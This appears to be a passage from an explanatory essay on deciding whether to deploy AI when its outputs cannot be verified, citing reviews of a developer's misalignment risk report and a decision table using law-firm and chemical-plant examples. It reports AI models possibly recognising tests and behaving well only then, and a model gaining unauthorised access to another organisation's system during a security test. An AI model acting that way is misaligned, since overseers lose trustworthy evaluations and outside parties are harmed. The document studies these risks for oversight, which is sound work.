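AI developers face the same difficulty when they try to show that a powerful model won't cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) covers the risks from the company's AI models, including *misalignment*, which means that an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend. According to the report, Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low".

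Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reads much like a safety case. It supports its rating with a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company is very unlikely to have overlooked severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

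METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

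These judgements are compatible. A model with limited capabilities can be low risk even if nobody knows how it is disposed to behave, but that reassurance won't last as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed with an earlier Anthropic assessment.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. More access might not have settled the matter. METR later saw extensive private data when it assessed a different risk, that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found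 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

A developer also can't rely on counting harmful incidents, because it may not see them. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real system during a security test. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic didn't discover this until August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

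Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. So none of the five conditions holds for catastrophic misalignment. The signs may stay hidden for months, there are no earlier catastrophes to learn from, developers keep replacing the models, and the harm has no obvious upper limit.

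### What to do when a task fails the test

An organisation that can neither verify the outputs nor validate the procedure still has several choices.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The existing method is good enough, or a failure would be disastrous | People lose whatever the AI would have improved |
| Narrow the task | Reviewers can verify part of the output | Staff may gradually use the AI for the rest |
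| Delay | Better evidence will arrive by a known date | Waiting achieves nothing if nobody is running a test |
| Make actions reversible | Errors come to light while there is time to undo them | Some harm comes from failing to act |
| Accept the risk openly | The AI seems better than the existing method, and the people exposed to the risk agree | Some of them will be harmed |

Suppose the law firm's lawyers cannot get the residual error rate below 0.64%. Before it decides, the firm should measure how many of the summaries its juniors write contain a serious error. If the figure is 0.3%, it should refuse the AI. If it is 1.5%, refusing would hurt clients, and one of the other choices is probably better.

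Narrowing the task is the easiest option, for example by using the AI only for dates and fees. A delay makes sense if the firm has something to try in the meantime, such as having lawyers list the termination rights before they see the draft. Cotra notes that two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have also reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

To make errors reversible, the firm could have a lawyer read the original contract before a client does anything final, such as giving notice or signing a renewal. If clients take such a step on 40 of the 900 contracts each week, the reading would take about 13 hours a week at 20 minutes per contract. This check would catch a wrong notice period before it did any damage, but it wouldn't help a client who stays in a bad contract because the summary omitted the right to leave.

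If the firm accepts the risk, it should say so in writing. In that document, the firm would give the measured error rates for the AI and for the juniors, tell clients which summaries are affected, and name a partner who can withdraw the system and whose bonus doesn't depend on keeping it. The firm would also set an expiry date and a trigger for withdrawal. The trigger has to be something the firm will see quickly, such as two serious errors in four weeks of audits.

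No trigger of this kind would make the chemical plant acceptable, because the first warning might be the accident. The regulator could instead allow a small pilot plant that holds too little of the chemical to hurt anyone outside the site. Engineers could then observe real failures while keeping the harm tolerable, but they would still have to show that a full-size plant behaves the same way.
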